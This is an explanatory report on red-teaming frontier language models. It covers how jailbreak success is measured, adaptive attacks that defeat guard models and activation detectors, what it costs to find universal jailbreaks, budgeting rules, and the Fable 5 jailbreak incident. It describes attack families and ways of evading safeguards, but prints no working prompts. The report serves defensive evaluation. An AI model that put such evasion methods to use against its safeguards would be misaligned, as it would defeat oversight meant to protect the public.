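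*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) offers a comparison with real use. The researchers collected 2.2 million conversations, mostly from general chatbot users, with some from hacking events and a site where people shared unusual chats. They analysed a sample of about 104,000, using measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was.

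Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than normal conversations. Of 36 comparisons between types of conversation, 33 showed negligible differences and three showed small ones, such as somewhat longer user messages in successful jailbreaks. A red team that focuses mostly on elaborate attacks, such as optimised strings of gibberish or prompts with hundreds of invented examples, may learn little about how often ordinary users will get harmful answers.

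However, Creo and colleagues defined a successful jailbreak as a conversation in which an automated filter rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic. That definition counts trading insults with a chatbot as a jailbreak. It probably excludes a polite request for dangerous chemistry, and the filter might mistake a request in cipher for normal conversation. The method would therefore miss some of the most sophisticated attacks. The data are also old, from around 2023 and 2024. The study is good evidence about crude misuse but weak evidence for its broader conclusion that human jailbreaks have a practical ceiling on complexity.

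Real users also have different motives from professional testers. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed people who had tried to jailbreak a chatbot. Many wanted to explore its limits, entertain themselves or get information it had refused to give. Professional testers may not know much about these users. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), practitioners described limited contact with users, although one company recruited particularly aggressive users as testers.

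A team can't solve this just by varying its attacks more. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) points out that wider coverage can require phrases that real users are unlikely to write. A team should accept unrealistic prompts when looking for unknown weaknesses, but not when estimating the rate of harmful answers in live traffic. Reporting the two sets of results separately would be better than averaging them.

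### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks, and the defences mostly failed. Attackers who adapt can also invalidate the worst-query forecasts.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes tests of Vicuna with and without a guard model, a classifier that screens prompts and answers. A genetic search, which combines and mutates stock sentences, broke Vicuna on 74% of requests without the guard and 3% with it. An attacking model that rewrites its own prompts broke the guarded system on 19% of requests, using one-thirtieth of the search budget. A developer who had tested only the genetic search would have underestimated the guarded system's vulnerability to the second attack by a factor of about six.

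They also tested a detector that reads the model's internal activations. It distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it blocked none of the prompts from an attack designed to evade it, because the attack's search had moved the prompts' scores into the harmless range.

### The study of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

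Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, cited in earlier sections, shows how these errors can combine in a large test of recent models. The paper's latest version covers Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories, and the attackers were open models that do not refuse harmful tasks.

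Franco used four families of attack. In tree search, the attacking model develops the most promising of several prompts. In iterative refinement, it rewrites a prompt after reading each refusal. In one-shot persuasion, it reframes the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback. The fourth family, listed below as static templates, consists of the static disguises described earlier.

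A scoring model flagged possible successes during the attacks. Five judge models, each from a different company, then reviewed the flagged answers, and Franco counted a success only if at least four judges classified the answer as harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial) | not run |
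| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

In nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, static templates produced 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. A team that used only these templates would have estimated a failure rate for Opus 4.8 about 50 times lower than the rate under tree search.

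Adaptation may explain only part of tree search's advantage, because slightly more than half of its successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, when the attacker had received little or no feedback. Much of the advantage may come from writing a new prompt for each request instead of reusing a template.

Fable 5.1 had the highest failure rate on the two attacks that all three models faced, mainly because of persuasion. A single persuasive prompt succeeded against it 18 times as often as against Fable 5. A company that upgraded from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and relied on the old test results would have missed this.

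The models' weak points hardly overlapped. With tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 did worst on the phishing, ransomware and exploit requests mentioned earlier, followed by evading age checks (19.8%). Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%), and Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%). The newest model, Fable 5.1, still improved on Fable 5 in child-safety requests, where the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

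#### Counting only the prompts that a model answered

Some of Fable 5's advantage came from saying nothing. It returned a non-empty response to 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Franco recalculated the rates without the empty responses:

| Attack, answered prompts only | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
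| One-shot persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Under tree search, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 nearly disappears, but Fable 5.1 still fails under persuasion about 14 times as often as Fable 5. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the recalculated rates no longer compare the models on identical attempts, because each model answered a different set of prompts. An empty response is also a good outcome for a developer who wants to prevent harm. The original rates are better for estimating what an attacker will obtain, and the recalculated ones for understanding why.

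#### Changes between rounds and missing results

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and with a newer attacking model, Qwen3.8 27B instead of Qwen3 32B. Fable 5.1's higher failure rate could partly reflect a better attacker. Franco argues that a better attacker should have improved all attacks about equally, whereas the increase was far larger for persuasion. He also argues that it should not have made child-safety attacks less successful. Both arguments help, but the first isn't decisive, because a newer model might be especially good at writing a persuasive prompt on the first try, while tree search gives a weaker writer several chances. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done this. He considers the direction of the change reliable and its exact size uncertain.

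The scoring model, which flagged possible successes during tree search, also changed. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the flagged answers for Fable 5.1, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. The new scoring model may have flagged only the clearest successes. The judges never saw unflagged answers, so they couldn't catch any successes it missed.

The iterative refinement test on Fable 5 is incomplete because a software error stopped it after 27 of the 55 subcategories. The full test could have produced a success rate above or below the reported 4.70%, since the missing subcategories might be easier or harder to attack. Franco calls that rate a lower bound, but this is true only of the number of successes. The same test covered 38 subcategories for Opus 4.8, and he abandoned it for Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

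The ranking depends partly on the voting rule. Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule, but Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges' votes were enough to count an answer as harmful. Fable 5.1 did worst when at least three votes were required. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the five judges, labeled only 20% of the flagged answers harmful, while the others ranged from 58% to 67%, so the results of a rule requiring all five votes would have depended mostly on that judge.

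### Tests that can reveal a misleading sample

A developer can test a defence on a family of attacks left out of its training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) did this in turn with four families of attack that try to extract a product's hidden instructions. The detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a similar success for a jailbreak defence, which rejected 96.4% of attacks after training only on plain harmful requests and 96.6% after training on three kinds of attack.

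These are good results, but a held-out family is still a fixed set of attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. A defence that fails this test has probably learned to recognise particular attacks. Even if it passes, it still needs to be tested against attackers who adapt to it.

Splitting attacks by date is harder to manipulate than choosing which family to leave out. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested defences against encoded attacks, using four that did not exist when the researchers fixed the defence's instructions. The main result held for eight of ten guard-target combinations. But all four new attacks used images, while most of the older ones used text, so the test could not fully separate the effect of the attacks being new from the effect of their format. The researchers also left out each of their 11 attacks in turn and found that a central finding depended on a single attack.

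The June 2026 version of Franco's study used three judges and counted an attack as successful if two voted that it was. One judge had approved nearly everything, so a success usually needed only one more vote. With a second panel of five judges and a four-vote rule, confirmed successes fell from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5. The tree-search rate on child-safety requests to Opus 4.8 fell from 27.6% to 18.6%. Fable 5 was still the more robust model, so the comparison between the two was more reliable than the rates themselves.

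With the new judges, confirmed successes from iterative refinement on Fable 5 rose from 162 to 177, so the judges were not simply stricter. A second panel should also review a random sample of answers that the first scorer did not flag, because a panel that sees only flagged answers can find false alarms but not missed successes. People should label some of the flagged answers and some of the unflagged ones.

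A red team can test a forecast by writing it down before seeing new results, as Williams and colleagues did for misbehaviour in ordinary conversations. Suppose a team predicts a 1% success rate for 500 independent attacks from a new group of testers, or about five successes. If 15 attacks succeed, the forecast was almost certainly wrong, because a 1% success rate would produce 15 or more successes less than 0.1% of the time.

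*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* used tests of seven individual safeguards to estimate how they would perform as a stack, then attacked the stack itself. Attacks succeeded more often than estimated in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The stack also refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with an estimated 60%.

After release, reports from users and outside researchers can disprove a forecast that a kind of failure will not occur. They are less useful for checking a predicted rate, because people report the attacks that worked and seldom record how many they tried.

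## How should a red-teaming budget be spent?

No red team can try every technique on every request. The AI Security Leaderboard, which FAR.AI published in July 2026, provides unusually detailed evidence on what different ways of spending a budget achieve. It is by Timm and colleagues, whose 67 building blocks and 1,500 attacks came up earlier.

Twenty-three of the building blocks are core strategies that carry the harmful request. The other 44 modify an attack, for example by adding a persona, encoding the text or sending a follow-up message. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random from the more than 100 million possible combinations. One experienced red-teamer assembled another 500, choosing combinations that tend to work. In each set, the 23 core strategies appeared about equally often.

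The 360 requests cover five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 in each. Trying every attack on every request would have taken 2.16 million attempts across four models. Timm and colleagues instead began with eight requests per domain, which took 240,000 attempts. If an attack worked on at least half of a domain's eight requests, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

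The small first stage rarely rejects a broadly effective technique. A technique that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight, while one that works on 20% has a 6% chance. Most of the budget therefore goes to attacks that might be universal.

### Random and expert attacks

The table shows how many attacks were universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Of 1,000 random attacks | Of 500 expert-guided attacks |
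|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

An expert-guided attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert-guided jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. But all 500 reflect one expert's judgment, so another expert might have done better or worse.

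Random attacks are drawn from a known pool by a known rule, so their success rate, unlike the expert's 77%, estimates the rate for the whole pool. They also show which building blocks help, because the software varied the blocks independently. The five blocks that the expert favoured most, compared with random search, all raised the success rate in the random attacks. Five that the expert left out made almost no difference or lowered it. A team without an experienced red-teamer could run random attacks first and build a second round from the blocks that worked.

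Expert and random attacks tended to succeed most often against the same combinations of model and domain. Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates of both across ten such combinations and found a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. This suggests a team can use cheap random attacks to find the weak domains, then send its experts there. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, similarly proposes that governments use such results to direct limited testing budgets.

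The correlation deserves some caution because the ten combinations come from only two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even if all ten were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 0.98. The two sets of attacks also used the same building blocks, which makes agreement more likely. An expert with entirely different techniques might find different weak domains.

Random attacks are less useful for deciding where to focus testing of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which no universal jailbreak turned up in any domain. Plain requests, sent without a jailbreak, might give a hint. When Timm and colleagues sent GPT-5.6 Sol the technical requests this way, OpenAI's system blocked 80.6% of the biology and cyber requests before the model produced an answer, but only 2.8% of the chemical ones. The model itself refused almost all the rest. The chemical safeguards may therefore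 depend more on the model's own refusals, which would make chemistry a sensible area to test next.

#### Did the judge hide jailbreaks in biology?

Random search found no universal jailbreaks for biology on any of the four models. The automated judge may be part of the reason. When checked against human labels, it missed 20 of the 60 real jailbreaks in biology. If it missed a third of successes for every technique, a technique that worked every time would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold.

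Ten expert-guided attacks passed the threshold for biology on the older Grok 4.3, so it was possible to reach. All four providers also blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model answered, which is independent evidence of strong safeguards. Still, people should read the answers from biology attacks that scored between about 50% and 75% before treating the domain as clean.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

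FAR.AI reports a cost per universal jailbreak of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure is the amount spent on random attacks against the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. The figures leave out the cost of building the tools.

A plain average has two problems. An attacker usually needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 found on Grok 4.5 could be versions of the same idea. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what an attacker would spend to find one and confirm that it is reliable:

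cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

The redundancy factor corrects for near-duplicates. The researchers measure the overlap between two attacks by dividing the number of building blocks they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring blocks common to every attack. Suppose ten attacks work equally well and every pair has an overlap of 0.5. The method counts them as 10²/(10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8 separate attacks, and multiplies the cost by 5.5. With no overlap, the factor would be 1.

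These are the corrected costs:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. In the corrected table, a cyber jailbreak costs $206, the most of the four domains where random search succeeded. Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro by either method, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the ranking of domains.

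Whether near-duplicates should raise the cost at all is debatable. An attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's own pool will find one of ten similar jailbreaks as quickly as one of ten unrelated ones. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, which might contain none of the similar jailbreaks. It also matters to a developer, who may be able to stop all ten similar jailbreaks with one fix.

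#### A lower bound when nothing was found

Testing found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost per jailbreak can't be calculated by dividing by the number found. Timm and colleagues instead use the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of about three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 attacks in the pool. An attacker would therefore need to test at least 333 candidates on average, and the researchers estimate that testing 333 would cost $14,200.

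This bound depends on how much FAR.AI tested. With 500 clean attacks instead of 1,000, it would have been about $7,100 for the same model. The bound is also the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biology safeguards of the two weaker models, so we can't use it to tell which is hardest to break. The true cost of finding a universal jailbreak could be $15,000 or $15 million, or the pool may not contain one.

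Timm and colleagues describe the bound as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, but their formula gives an average. If one candidate in 333 works, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding a working one within the first 100 and spending less than a third of the average spend.

A skilled attacker might also spend much less, because the bound assumes random search with fixed attacks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Anyone who pays to find a jailbreak can also post it online, where other attackers can use it for free.

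#### Why screening saves so much

Timm and colleagues calculated how the cost would change if an attacker first tried each candidate on a few requests and ran the full 103-request test only on candidates that worked at least half the time. The costs below are medians across the five domains.

| Requests in the screen | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | $925 | $3,300 |
| 1 | $129 | $323 |
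| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

Screening each candidate with a single request cuts the cost by 86% for Grok 4.5 and 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because most candidates fail the screen and need no further testing. Screening with more than about five requests costs more than it saves.

A red team has a reason to screen each technique with slightly more requests than an attacker would. An attacker who rejects a technique that works can move on to another candidate, but a developer wants to know about it. Screening with one request rejects a quarter of the techniques that work 75% of the time. Screening with eight loses only about 3% of them and costs about a third more than screening with three.

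### More requests or more attempts?

The more secure the model, the more attempts a team needs before it sees any failures. All four models in FAR.AI's test now have newer rivals or successors. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, listed the chance that one jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical weapons as 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance, a team would need about 51 attempts on Neon and 213 on Astra for a 95% chance of at least one success.

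A red team with a fixed number of attempts can better measure how widely a technique works by trying many requests once than by trying a few repeatedly. Suppose a technique has a 40% chance of success on half of all requests and no chance on the rest, so its average success rate is 20%. With one attempt at each of 100 requests, the standard error of the estimate is 4 percentage points. With ten attempts at each of ten requests, it is about 7 points, because the result depends heavily on which ten requests the team chose.

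Trying each request once can't show what repeated attempts would achieve, because a technique with a 20% chance of success on every request would look the same as one that always works on 20% of requests and never on the rest. Forecasts for larger numbers of attempts therefore need some repetition, such as the ten tries per request that worked well in Feng and colleagues' simulation.

The purpose of the forecast also determines how to distribute the repeated attempts. A team should give each request about the same number of attempts if it wants to predict the share that will eventually break the model. If it wants to predict the single worst request, it needs accurate figures only for the most dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that testers could stop sampling early from requests that look unlikely to be among the worst, though they did not test how much this would save.

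Confirming that a technique is universal can take hundreds of requests if its true success rate is close to the 75% threshold. By Timm and colleagues' method, distinguishing a true rate of 85% from the threshold takes 103 requests, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a technique at the threshold and a 20% chance of missing one at 85%. Distinguishing 80% takes 441 requests, and 95% takes only 21. FAR.AI's final stage had 72 requests per domain. A technique that scored 75% on those could plausibly have a true rate between 64% and 84%. Few decisions depend on where in that range the true rate falls, so a team would usually do better to spend the money on other techniques.

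### A cheap or a capable attacking model?

Many red teams use a language model to write their attacks. A more capable one may write better attacks, but each attack costs more.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first trained away the attackers' refusals, because a model that refuses to take part would look like a weak attacker. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, using four published methods that imitate human persuasion. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

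An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Against any one target, what mattered was the gap between the two models. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both as fractions, then

gap = log(a/(1 − a)) − log(t/(1 − t))

log(ASR/(1 − ASR)) ≈ 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The numbers 1.73 and −0.79 are medians across the targets. For equally capable models, the formula gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 31%. An attacker that scores 80% would succeed on about 71% of requests against a target that scores 60%. If the scores were reversed, the rate would be about 8%.

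A low success rate may therefore show only that the attacker was too weak. A team that keeps the same attacking model while its targets become more capable will see success rates fall even if the safeguards stay the same. Panfilov and colleagues forecast the same problem for human red-teamers once models surpass them in capability.

The evidence from human testers is less clear. In a December 2025 talk, Davies, who works on red teaming at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness in a public competition where people attacked many models. He attributes the large improvements to companies' investment in classifiers and safety training. Panfilov and colleagues' own data offer some support for this, because four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. The researchers excluded these four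 when calculating how well capability predicted a target's vulnerability. The capability gap is probably more useful for choosing an automated attacker than for judging how secure a target is.

Automated attacks usually include a judge model that scores each answer and guides the next attempt. Many teams pay for an expensive judge, but Panfilov and colleagues also found that changing the judge while keeping the attacker fixed hardly affected the success rate over 25 attempts. A better judge helped only in picking the single best prompt. A team that evaluates every answer afterwards can therefore use a cheap judge during the attack, provided that the final judge is accurate.

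#### Forecasting which model to use

The formula leaves out price. Jones and colleagues tested whether the worst-query forecasts described earlier could help a red team with a fixed budget choose between the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find the query with the highest elicitation probability. They assumed that a Sonnet query cost 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku query, so the team could have, for example, 50,000 queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet.

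For each of 223 combinations of budget, price and pilot size, the researchers took 100 to 1,000 pilot queries from each model, forecast the worst query each would find, and picked the model with the higher forecast. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often and 50% for guessing. When the models' true results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

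Many of the wrong choices made little difference, because the two models would have done about equally well. In one example, the forecast correctly favoured Haiku. Sonnet did better with the same number of queries and improved faster as the number grew, but ten times as many queries from Haiku still included a more dangerous query than any from Sonnet.

An improvement from 54% to 63% is modest, and the experiment did not count the pilot queries against the team's budget. Even at the lowest price ratio, 1,000 pilot queries from Sonnet cost as much as 10,000 from Haiku, which was the entire budget in the smallest settings. A pilot makes sense when the main test will be many times larger. Otherwise, a team could split its budget between the two models and avoid the risk of choosing the worse one.

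### How long do experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute measures how much effort its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The increase mentioned earlier, from ten minutes to over seven hours, was for biological misuse.

Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The time also varies within a single model. Davies reports that breaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A team that gives every domain one hour would waste most of it in the weak domains and probably find nothing in the strong ones.

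Davies calls time a rough metric. It depends on the expert's skill and on which attacks the expert already knows. For example, the ten-minute jailbreak of the older model used a public attack. New tools can also make old figures obsolete. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### A rule for when to stop

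These results suggest a rule that a team could write down before it starts:

1. Choose the largest share of universal jailbreaks in the attack pool that the team is willing to miss, and divide three by it. For a share of 0.3%, that means 1,000 random attacks, and for 0.1% it means 3,000.
2. Screen each attack on about eight requests per domain, and test the survivors on about 100 new ones. Once an attack passes, stop random testing in that domain until the developer has made a repair, then start the count again with new attacks.
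3. In domains where all the random attacks fail, have experts make adaptive attacks. Choose the average effort, T, that the team wants to be able to rule out, and stop after 3T hours without a universal jailbreak.

The rule of three also applies to time. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour and needs T hours on average to find a jailbreak, the chance of finding nothing in 3T hours is e^(−3), or 5%. Ruling out a jailbreak that takes seven hours on average, with 95% confidence, therefore requires 21 hours without a success. A team that stopped after one hour would miss it 87% of the time.

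The assumption of a constant chance per hour is doubtful. An expert who has run out of ideas may learn nothing from the last ten hours, so it would be better to divide the 21 hours among several people who start separately. Even then, they may all know the same published techniques.

The random stage covers only attacks made from its pool of building blocks, so adding new blocks may be more useful than running another 2,000 attacks made from the old ones. Errors by the judge can also produce a clean result, as may have happened in biology.

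A team under pressure to finish could also easily get around the rule by lowering T when the experts find nothing, or by deciding that an awkward success was outside the test's scope. Giving the written rule to someone outside the team before testing begins would make this harder.

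## When is a model safe enough to release or keep in use?

In June 2026, the US government had to decide what to do about Claude Fable 5 without an agreed written rule for when a model is safe enough to release or keep in use. Fable 5 is the general-release version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Both run on the same underlying model, so only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the model's most dangerous abilities.

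Two days after the release, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the events that followed to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for all users.

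The government has said little about its evidence. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner". Unnamed sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the model that threatened national security. One of them, who knew the government's thinking, said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Amazon confirmed only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. The company is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

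Anthropic said on the day of the order that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had seen it find a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later added in a post that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked ordinary defensive questions. She is an outside expert, but Anthropic chose to show her the report.

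### What each side inferred from the same outputs

The government apparently reasoned that if one technique got past the safeguards, the same technique or a similar one might give access to the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. This reasoning has some basis, since techniques often work on requests their makers never tried. But Fable 5's classifiers also block many harmless tasks, and getting a harmless task past them is weak evidence that a plainly harmful one would get past too.

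Anthropic reasoned that the jailbreak was minor because the outputs were harmless. Its comparison with weaker models is good evidence about those particular outputs, but much poorer evidence about what the technique could have produced on harder tasks. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't report in its post how many other tasks it tried.

A simple, direct test would be to draw 59 tasks at random from those the classifiers must block and try the technique on each. If it failed on all 59, testers could be 95% confident that it works on fewer than 5% of such tasks. That result would answer the government's worry about this technique, but not about others.

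Stronger evidence about the safeguards already existed. According to CNAS, Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 reported that the UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it evidently did not count this one as universal.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained its new classifier against the reported technique. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 was among the models that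 could find the same flaws. So the classifier may have changed little about what users of this technique could learn.

### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic divides jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that the classifiers block only as a precaution, or occasionally something ambiguous. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help from the model. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

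The three categories combine two separate properties: how harmful the unblocked behaviour is and how many behaviours the technique unblocks. Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as usually low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. That is reasonable when the attacker's project has many steps, but a single answer could still be very serious if it revealed an unknown flaw in software that hospitals or banks depend on.

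The exploit in Amazon's report shows how much the classification depends on judgement. Anthropic lists exploit development among the "high-risk dual use" activities that it intends Fable 5 to block. It could reasonably call this case minor, since much weaker models could write the same code. But Anthropic also has an interest in reaching that conclusion, because its product is under threat of a ban.

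### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies also plan a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. The scale has four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
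| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding gets level 0, however broad or easy the technique is.

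Assessors may raise the resulting level but never lower it, so a developer can't argue down an inconvenient total. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it are that a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, that no repair is likely soon, or that the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other unrepaired ones. The developer can still dispute the axis scores. The capability gain score matters most because a zero there overrides the rest.

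Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could, but one that produces the same output today scores zero because every scanner can detect the flaw. By the same logic, Amazon's finding would score zero if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

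#### What breadth leaves out

Breadth measures how well an attack generalises, by counting how many different tasks the technique works on. The estimate depends on how many tasks the testers tried. A technique that works on three out of three randomly chosen tasks might, at 95% confidence, work on as few as 37% of them. If a technique has been tried on only one task, its breadth is unknown, not necessarily low. The draft gives a score of zero to a technique that works on only one vulnerability, so before giving that score, assessors need to check that the technique failed on others.

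Even a perfect measure of breadth describes only the technique that someone found. Suppose testers find one level 1 jailbreak in each of two models, the first after an hour of testing and the second after 2,000 hours. The jailbreaks get the same score, but the first model probably has many more undiscovered weaknesses. To estimate how many, a government would also need to know how long the testers worked, what they tried and how often it failed. Amazon's report prompted a decision about the whole model, but the public accounts give none of this information.

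CNAS proposes different axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that lasts through a long conversation or an agent's extended task. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for this, although an attacker who wants a model to carry out a whole cyberattack needs a jailbreak that lasts. CNAS also recommends that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and test them on other companies' models. Testing variants would show whether a finding belongs to a larger family, which would help with the main weakness of scoring a single finding.

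### Why a success rate can't be the threshold

A government might prefer to avoid case-by-case judgements by setting a maximum success rate for attacks. Suppose it chose 1 in 100,000, which sounds strict. If attackers make 200,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^200,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86%

The same success rate means very different things for products that face different numbers of attacks:

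| Attempts | Chance at 1 in 1,000 | Chance at 1 in 100,000 | Chance at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 200,000 | nearly 100% | 86% | 2% |
| 10 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

Keeping the chance of at least one successful attack below 5% over 200,000 attempts would require a success rate of less than about 1 in 3.9 million per attempt. By the rule of three, a red team would need almost 12 million independent tests without a successful attack to demonstrate that. If every release had to meet this standard, few companies could release a model.

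An 86% chance of at least one successful attack may be acceptable if the attack produces a rude joke or a software flaw that any scanner could find. If it produces instructions that could help someone cause thousands of deaths, even a 2% chance might be too high. The acceptable probability therefore depends on how severe a success would be and on what happens before and after it.

Monitoring can limit the number of attempts. If a provider closes an account after 20 suspicious messages, an attacker with a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt would need about 5,000 accounts on average to succeed. That might stop a lone attacker, but it would do nothing against 200,000 people who each try once.

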